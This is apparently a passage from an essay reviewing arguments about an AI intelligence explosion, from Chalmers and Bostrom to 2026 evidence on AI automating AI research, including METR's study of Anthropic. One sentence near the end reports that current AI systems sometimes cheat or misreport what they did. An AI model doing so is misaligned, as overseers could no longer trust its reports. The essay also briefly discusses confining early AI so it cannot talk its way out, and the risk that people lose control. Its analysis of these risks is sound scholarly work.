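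The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he went further and claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one, and most computer scientists believe it is false. But P and NP concern how the time needed to solve problems grows as the problems get larger, and it isn't obvious why that should rule out one modest step above the human level. Chalmers pointed out in his reply that the extension premise needs only one such step. He expects later machines to find new methods of their own.

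Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that designing a mind better than ours would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain by brute force and understand it afterwards, and that evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by routes very different from the human one. Later progress in AI supports Chalmers on this point. Developers did not need a complete psychology of mathematicians, or even a full understanding of their own models, to build models that prove new theorems.

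One could also deny the extension premise by claiming that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that human-level intelligence happens to be the most that people can create. Chalmers thinks both claims are possible but not very plausible. It would be a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's loop into a proof by mathematical induction. Such a proof shows that a claim is true of the first case and that, if it is true of one case, it is true of the next. The claim is therefore true of every case.

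Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator. The gap in intelligence between them is δ, and one system counts as *significantly* more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₂ is a machine created by AI₁ and significantly more intelligent than it, and so on. AI₁ exists by assumption. If any AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too. Enough steps of this size eventually lead to AI++.

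The claim that each machine leads to the next depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it, then the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine they could design.

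Chalmers describes how this might fail, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If people score 100 on some scale, the two cases look like this:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the machines pass a hundred times the human score in the 49th generation. With halving gains, every machine is better than its designer, but none scores above about 121.4. In that case the induction fails at the second machine. Each machine must beat its designer by at least 10%, as AI₁ did, and the machine that scores 115.5 beats AI₁ by only 5%, so it does not qualify as AI₂.

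McDermott called the argument unsound, saying that ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions already rule out such increases, because each step must be at least δ. McDermott would have to attack the proportionality thesis instead. This reply is logically correct, but it only moves the disagreement to that thesis, which anyone who expects the gains to shrink will also reject.

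Whether gains are proportionate also depends on the scale. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, so that every gain is 100%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and the gains are 15%, 13% and 12%. Chalmers recognizes this problem and asks for a measure that agrees well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuition is not much help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% or 5% better than another.

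In his brief positive case for the thesis, Chalmers says that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is that Alan Turing and an average person differ relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This shows that a somewhat better designer can produce a far better product, but the thesis is about products that are themselves designers, and Turing's computer could not design anything. To support the thesis, one would want a case where a somewhat better designer made a better designer, and there were none in 2010.

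Chalmers's argument works with a weaker thesis. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, over perhaps a hundred generations, not for all possible minds or forever.

In his reply, Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience made at a discussion in Berkeley. If we could train a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can learn only so much. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that machines are not limited by a fixed brain. Still, the parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish its conclusion, which depends on whether gains in a particular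 field carry over from one generation to the next.

Chalmers thought his argument's success might largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentators had focused on it. Philosophers have since debated the singularity hypothesis more broadly. Thorstad argues against it, while Tom Davidson and a co-author defend it in *Rebooting the singularity*.

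The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord objected that if a machine can compute only what a Turing machine can, it can never create one that computes more, so AI will never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require computing more than a Turing machine can. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so one class can include very different levels of intelligence. He added that the theorem behind the objection concerns a machine that works with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could observe and manipulate noncomputational processes in nature, if there are any, might use them to build something that no Turing machine could imitate.

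### An explosion without intelligence

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence is a single thing that people can measure in any system. Many researchers doubt this, and the weak form of the difference-in-kind objection denies it. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His new version requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. G has to grow from one machine to the next, and enough growth in G has to bring growth in H.

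More exactly, let $G(x)$ be how much of the capacity a system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ in any system that $x$ could create. $G$ is self-amplifying, starting from us, if it meets two conditions. People must be able to create something with more of it than they have, so $G'(\text{us})>G(\text{us})$. And among the systems that descend from us in this way, whenever $G(a)>G(b)$,

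$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)}\ \ge\ \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

This inequality is the proportionality thesis applied to $G$, whether $G$ is programming ability or something else. If people have $G=1$ and can build a machine with $G=1.1$, that machine has 1.1 times our ability. It can therefore create systems at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can create, which gives $1.1\times1.1=1.21$. The third machine can reach at least 1.331, and the $n$th at least $1.1^n$.

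The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in reasoning took a thousandfold rise in programming ability, gains of 10% a generation in programming ability would produce it in 73 generations instead of 49. The machines that improve themselves need not have H. Chalmers doubts that better designers are happier, for example, but they might be better at creating happy systems.

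The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure of intelligence people devise will be distorted by their own point of view. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

Restated this way, the argument no longer depends on the premise that people and machines both think. As with Good's "activities", it requires only some ability, such as programming, at which people and machines can be compared by their results. Chalmers notes that the loop could even start from a system far below the human level overall, provided that it was good at improving itself. Later, when he discusses what values such machines should have, he does assume that AI+ will be "personlike" enough to describe as thinking, reasoning and making decisions, though he concedes that this description may be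 a sort of anthropomorphism.

Giving up the premise leaves room for the weak form of the objection, which doubts that H increases with G. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and many psychologists explain this by a general intelligence that underlies them all. If machines don't share whatever produces this pattern in people, a machine could become a superb programmer without becoming any better at medicine or politics. To use this doubt against the argument, a critic has to name an H that people care about and explain why no amount of G would produce it.

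### What might get in the way

Chalmers distinguishes several kinds of obstacle to a singularity and reserves the word "defeater" for cases where the capacity exists but nobody uses it.

Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to ours, people might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns might diminish, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. He also considers the worry that a process of small improvements could get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even if better designs exist. He answers that designers can sometimes see a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it.

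If machines came close to such a limit, speed and numbers might partly make up for it. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as a human is beyond a dog, if not a mouse. The Manhattan Project comparison is generous, since much of those five years went into building factories and reactors.

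Correlation obstacles arise when some capacity G explodes but the capacities people care about do not grow with it. For instance, programming ability might increase rapidly with no gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation an open question, but suspects it will be enough to make an explosion interesting.

Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a global war or a lack of energy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) proposed another. He argued that if a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated worlds, and we probably live in one. Our creators would then destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, much as researchers leave programs running overnight, and could guard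 against any danger from the unwatched ones.

Motivational defeaters are cases where someone could create the next machine but doesn't want to, or where someone else prevents it. Chalmers considered these the most likely defeaters. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might stop the work because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power might then get there first. The machines might also decline to create successors, perhaps because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that doing so would not be in their interest.

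In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan develops this last possibility. He argues that humans cannot help treating the self as deeply separate from the world, a habit that evolved because it helps an organism survive. Artificial minds that could copy, split and merge their memories might lack the habit, or overcome it more easily. Such a mind might feel no wish to reproduce or improve itself. If that were the only kind of AI+ possible, the explosion would stop before AI++, because this difference in kind between human and machine minds would remove the motive for it, though not the ability. Shanahan doesn't predict this outcome, and adds that machines might reach AI++ before they lost interest.

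### Understanding, consciousness and a body

Three of the wholehearted skeptics in the symposium feared that AI would leave out something human. Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn a culture. Chalmers says none of them really engaged with his premises. Awret reads Greenfield and Heylighen more charitably, as denying both that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it.

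Searle holds that a machine could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. Chalmers gives two replies. In 2010 he defined "intelligence" functionally for this argument, so that only the outputs a system produces or would produce count. Even if Searle is right, he says, machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world. In 2012 he added that one can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument. He argued that emulation and evolution give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, that extendible methods would take them further, and that machines that understood more could create machines that understood more still.

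The substitution is a little hasty. If understanding is more than behavior, an emulation might behave like a person without understanding like one, and the emulation argument would no longer show that machines will understand anything. The stipulation is safer, and it is enough to support the conclusion about outputs.

Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that consciousness depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that work in exactly the same way, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness is missing at the end, it must have vanished suddenly or faded out. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, there was a stage at which the person had lost most of their experience, perhaps all of its color, and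 sincerely reported that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the person would stay conscious throughout.

Chalmers grants that the strange alternatives are logically possible, and he also assumes that exact working replacements for neurons can exist. His argument applies only to systems that copy the organization of a brain. Language models don't copy that organization, so a person could accept every step and still deny that today's models are conscious.

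The objection about bodies comes mainly from Heylighen, who holds in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence is rooted in rich sensory and motor contact with the outside world. Chalmers replies that if bodies and cultures are essential to intelligence, AI can include them. Engineers could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. This might take more resources, but he thinks the arguments otherwise still work. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values might act like a lack of resources and slow an explosion until it levels off. Chalmers finds the idea intriguing, but Heylighen's only reason for it is that values require a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

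This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must be isolated, but it gives less support to the words "soon after" in the amplification premise. Chalmers defends the speed of that step by adding that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. But faster hardware doesn't speed up the objects a robot handles or the people it learns from. A simulated environment could run faster, and Shanahan thinks a virtual body in a sufficiently faithful simulation is arguably enough for sophisticated thought. However, Chalmers expects that simulating anything like an entire physical world would take enormous computing power.

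His advice on safety makes the difficulty worse. He recommends creating the first AI systems in virtual worlds and giving them as little information about humans as possible, so that they cannot easily talk their way out. Such a machine would have a body of sorts and perhaps companions, but it would know very little of human culture, which is part of the environment he promised in his reply to the critics.

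## Whether machines that design machines would produce a runaway

A critic can grant that machines think, and that they will one day design better machines than people can, and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow. The improvements might shrink from one machine to the next, or take longer and longer to find. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom reduced the matter to a fraction, which Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out before attacking it:

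$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of the designers. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort each additional unit of intelligence requires. A machine that designs its successor raises the numerator, optimization power, because the successor is a better designer. It may also raise the denominator, recalcitrance, because it has used up an easy improvement and the remaining ones are harder.

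Bostrom assumes that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the optimization power. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent finds the next unit half as hard to gain. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the square of intelligence. On his figures, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

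### A worked example

Let $A$ be the level of AI on some scale, and suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{1+f}$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace at the start. The number $f$ is positive if better researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of new ideas, and negative if they don't. At $f=0$ growth is exponential, and Bostrom's scenario has $f=1$. The time needed to get from $A$ to $2A$ is

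$$\int_A^{2A}\frac{da}{k\,a^{1+f}}=\frac{1-2^{-f}}{fk}\,A^{-f}$$

so each doubling takes $2^{-f}$ times as long as the one before.

With $f=0.2$, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings take about 46 months in total. With $f=-0.2$, the factor is 1.15. The second doubling then takes 6.9 months and the third 7.9, and the total time grows without limit. AI still improves forever, but the percentage gain per year keeps falling.

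| Improvement over the start | $f=0.2$ | $f=0$ | $f=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 1,024 times | 35 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| about a million times | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| infinite | 46 months | never | never |

The two columns diverge slowly. The second doubling takes less than two months longer in the right-hand column than in the left, and nobody can date a doubling of AI ability that precisely. A company could easily mistake the early stages of a runaway for ordinary progress, or the reverse.

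In this model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this follows from raising $A$ to a power. If the rate is proportional to $A\log A$ instead, $A$ grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. This might happen if $A$ counts AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

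### Why the curve would stop short of infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Exponential growth in nature is often the lower part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears a limit. Faster growth could easily flatten too, because the matter and energy available for computing are limited. But if growth levelled off at a million times the present level, the left-hand column of the table would still be correct for 43 of its 46 months.

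Ord's more original point concerns the generation time, his term for how long one trip around the loop takes. The equation assumes that every improvement starts helping at once. In practice, a company has to train a new model before the model can do any research. Suppose that each round takes three months and that a machine at level $A$ adds $A^2$ to the level of the next. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The level rises more than a thousandfold in a year but remains finite after every round. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after three months.

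Ord proves that growth in such rounds can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and the gains add up without limit. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains. If each round takes half as long as the last, even a gain of one point per round is enough. Infinite growth therefore requires rounds that shrink toward zero length, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten them indefinitely.

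A fixed generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite within a finite time, but defenders of the thesis never needed infinite growth, and thousandfold growth in a year is still possible.

### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

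As a warning, he recalls a 1960 model in which world population reached infinity in 2026. Population did grow that way for a time, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Still, such a model can be accurate for a very long time before it fails. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth had sped up roughly in proportion to population over the last million years.

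Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems that remain, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones will not remove it.

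That seems right, but it doesn't show that $f$ is negative. Over 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of effort sustained the pace through about five doublings of capacity. If the chips themselves had done the research, the research workforce would have grown in step with capacity, far more than the increasing difficulty required. This comparison overstates the case for a runaway, because chipmakers also spent vastly more on factories and equipment, which extra researchers don't supply. Still, falling research productivity is compatible with a runaway, which depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

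Thorstad is more successful against Bostrom's particular assumption. Bostrom inferred that recalcitrance falls from a supposed record of capacity doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But effort rose eighteenfold, and capacity is not the same as intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The historical record therefore does not support $f=1$. However, a defender of the explosion does not need that value, since any $f$ above zero is enough.

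A separate objection also rests on the gap between capacity and intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

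But the ratings used in chess and Go are already logarithmic. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is about a ten-to-one favorite, and another 400 points makes it a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Neither scale is the true one, which is a problem for both Thorstad and Bostrom. The measure that matters in the loop is how much more research a better machine gets done.

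Thorstad's remaining objections are about bottlenecks and physical constraints. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Hardware has many possible bottlenecks. Someone has to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware could improve overnight. They apply less to software, because a company can copy an improvement to every machine it owns in an afternoon. This is why recent arguments for an explosion are mostly about software.

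### The fast-thinking dog

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, expects machines to surpass people but doubts that a runaway will follow. He gave six arguments for this doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near*, though he had himself published nearly the same list a year before Walsh.

Walsh's best-known argument reuses Vinge's fast-thinking dog. Walsh says the dog will never play chess, however fast it thinks, so speed alone does not bring intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tested this. He notes that trainers have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that some people who lack much of their brain think almost normally, so brains may be more general than they look. He also compares the dog to an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if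 it ran faster.

The processor is a poor comparison because it could recognize speech at higher speed only because people have already written the program, and the dog probably has no equivalent. Walsh is probably right about dogs, but the machines in Good's loop are assumed to be able to do research, and speeding up a competent researcher produces more research. The dog example shows only that a speed explosion could not begin with a machine that lacks the relevant ability.

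Walsh also objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. A brilliant mathematician may have no idea how to become a better one. Yampolskiy thinks this is probably the strongest of the six objections. He answers that superintelligence by definition surpasses people in every field, including AI research. That definition covers what a superintelligent machine could do, but not whether an ordinary machine that is good at mathematics will be good at building its successor. Answering that question takes experiments, and there were some results by 2026.

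Yampolskiy replies to the argument from diminishing returns that shrinking gains can add up without limit, as in $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$ This is true, but the sum grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. A machine that improved itself on this schedule would also progress slowly, unless the steps became rapidly shorter. If they did, by Ord's theorem, the same series of gains would reach infinity in finite time. Predicting a runaway therefore requires knowing how quickly the steps shorten as well as whether returns diminish.

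Walsh also argues that the universe limits how much any machine can compute, and that some problems have no general method of solution, however intelligent the solver. Yampolskiy had made both points himself, and had added that some problems leave no room for improvement once solved. Researchers completely solved checkers in 2007, for example, so no future machine can improve on perfect play. Yampolskiy now replies that the physical limits may be very far away and that superintelligence doesn't require solving unsolvable problems. Both replies seem adequate, because limits far above the human level would still leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion.

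Walsh's last argument is that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect a tipping point at the human level. Yampolskiy responds that people, given unlimited time and paper, can compute whatever a universal Turing machine can. But the same is true of every ordinary computer since the 1940s, and none has produced a runaway. A better answer is that the human level matters because people currently do the research. Once machines reach that level, they can take over the work, and the amount of research no longer depends on the number of people available to do it.

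### What would explode, and who would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He then imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world and considers how its acceleration would appear from inside and from outside.

If the computers become a thousand times faster and everything in the simulation speeds up together, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks run faster too. People outside see the society race ahead. For a while they can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually they can measure only broad statistical properties, and Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they see with intelligence. One of his reasons is that an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random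 noise to anyone without the key. He asks, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?"

The puzzle arises because Hutter's society is closed and speeds up evenly. Neither is true of AI systems doing research inside a company. People run them to produce proofs, programs and new models that outsiders can test. They also speed up unevenly. An agent that thinks faster still has to wait for its experiments to finish, so it would have plenty of evidence that something had changed. Such change is less visible in daily life. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that superintelligence of some sort has certainly arrived, and that not much has changed apart from a huge boom in data centers.

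Hutter's distinction helps in interpreting the recent estimates. Economists who model the loop usually let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software, because they can measure it. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model. As Ord remarks, growth in $A$ is a "labour explosion", which adds researchers but doesn't necessarily make them cleverer. Thorstad's doubts are about intelligence orders of magnitude beyond the human level. If a million competent researchers cannot do what one genius can, an estimate could show that the number of artificial researchers will explode without answering his doubts.

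### Estimates of the returns to research

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI took over AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. They based this on evidence about how much research effort past progress in software had required.

Both later joined Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a warning paper from September. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that improvements in software alone could accelerate AI progress until years of advances take months or less. Hardware would also improve, but new factories take years to build, whereas a company can start using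 a better model for research almost at once.

Their model is close to the worked example. If $E$ is the amount of research labor, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much faster progress becomes with more researchers, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research, $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the exponent becomes $1+\lambda-\beta$ and $f=\lambda-\beta$. The paper expresses the same condition as a ratio, $r=\lambda/\beta$, which it calls the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is greater than 1.

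Chan and colleagues take their numbers from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$ in three branches of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, which gives $f=0.39$. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about how fast training has recently become more efficient, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

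That calculation is very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three branches are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labor from the number of people who had published papers in each branch, which misses anyone in a neighboring field whose ideas helped. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to bigger computers. In that case, $r$ would be lower in a loop that runs on software alone. Other omissions make the estimates of $r$ too low. For example, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

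The value of $\lambda$, 1.40, is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that progress would less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. But the result depends far more on whether $r$ exceeds 1 than on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

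Chan and colleagues also estimate how many artificial researchers there might be. They think OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what might take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a reasonable margin for error. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's. Also, 20 million copies of one model may have the same ideas.

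### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

Researchers need computers both to run experiments and to run artificial colleagues. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of new researchers would have to share the same supply of chips for experiments. This is the most serious bottleneck, and there is little evidence on it.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this question in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). As Chan and colleagues summarize the result, an explosion through software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it may be possible if small experiments remain informative. Nobody yet knows which is the case. Small experiments can miss effects that appear only in very large models, but developers already predict a good deal about large models from small ones and might learn to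 do it better.

Forethought, the research organization that published Eth and Davidson's paper, suggests a way around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so researchers could keep running more experiments on the same chips. This helps only if experiments can stay small while the models they are about become more capable, which is the same unknown as before. Suppose a trustworthy experiment must use a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run. A better algorithm makes both the experiment and the large run more capable, but the company can still run only a hundred experiments with the computing power of one large run.

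Training takes time as well as chips. The longest runs now last three months or more, so a loop that needed one in every round would take at least three months per round. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or use more efficient methods to train it faster, but they say it is unclear how far either can go. A three-month wait in each round would rule out infinite growth but not rapid growth, as the example of 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 showed.

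Some tasks may also be hard to automate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth also brings in money, which pays for more research. They find that these two kinds of feedback together can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues take this to show that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. The result shows only what is possible in a model, and there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

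The warning paper is more cautious than its title and list of authors might suggest. It concludes that the path to an explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. It argues that governments should prepare anyway, since an explosion would leave little time to react. It calls for companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve, and for governments to develop the means to limit the pace. It warns that in an explosion, capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever was slightly ahead could gain overwhelming power.

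### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

The clearest change is in how much work companies hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. By the same company's figures, AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days, according to the policy institute GovAI's summary of the paper.

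These shares measure how much work people delegate, not how much faster the research goes. If AI instantly did 26% of the work and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent, which are presumably the hardest. The calculation leaves out AI's help with the work people still do themselves, so the true figure for August may well have been higher than 1.35.

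Other evidence concerns the quality of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on one test of reproducing results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later. The warning paper adds that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety, and in some situations are better at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated system also took a project from idea to finished paper, which passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. These results partly answer Walsh's objection about improving one's own abilities. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and current systems sometimes cheat or misreport what they did.

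### METR's study of Anthropic

Almost all these figures come from the companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complains that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. An exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the evaluation group METR. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

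Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks are estimated to have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

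The result surprised some forecasters, partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi says one could argue from public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace, which would fit Ramez Naam's view that there has been no acceleration so far. This gap between public and private evidence may widen. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced research abilities increasingly to themselves.

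A doubling of the pace is not in itself a sign of a runaway. The best scores on a similar index kept by the research group Epoch AI had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. So the case for the loop in 2026 depends on METR's judgment that AI caused most of the new acceleration, and much of the basis for that judgment is secret. Anthropic blacked out parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

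The 12-fold figure is less reliable than the 1.9 because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help. METR (2026) had itself raised similar concerns in May about an earlier Anthropic survey, criticizing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

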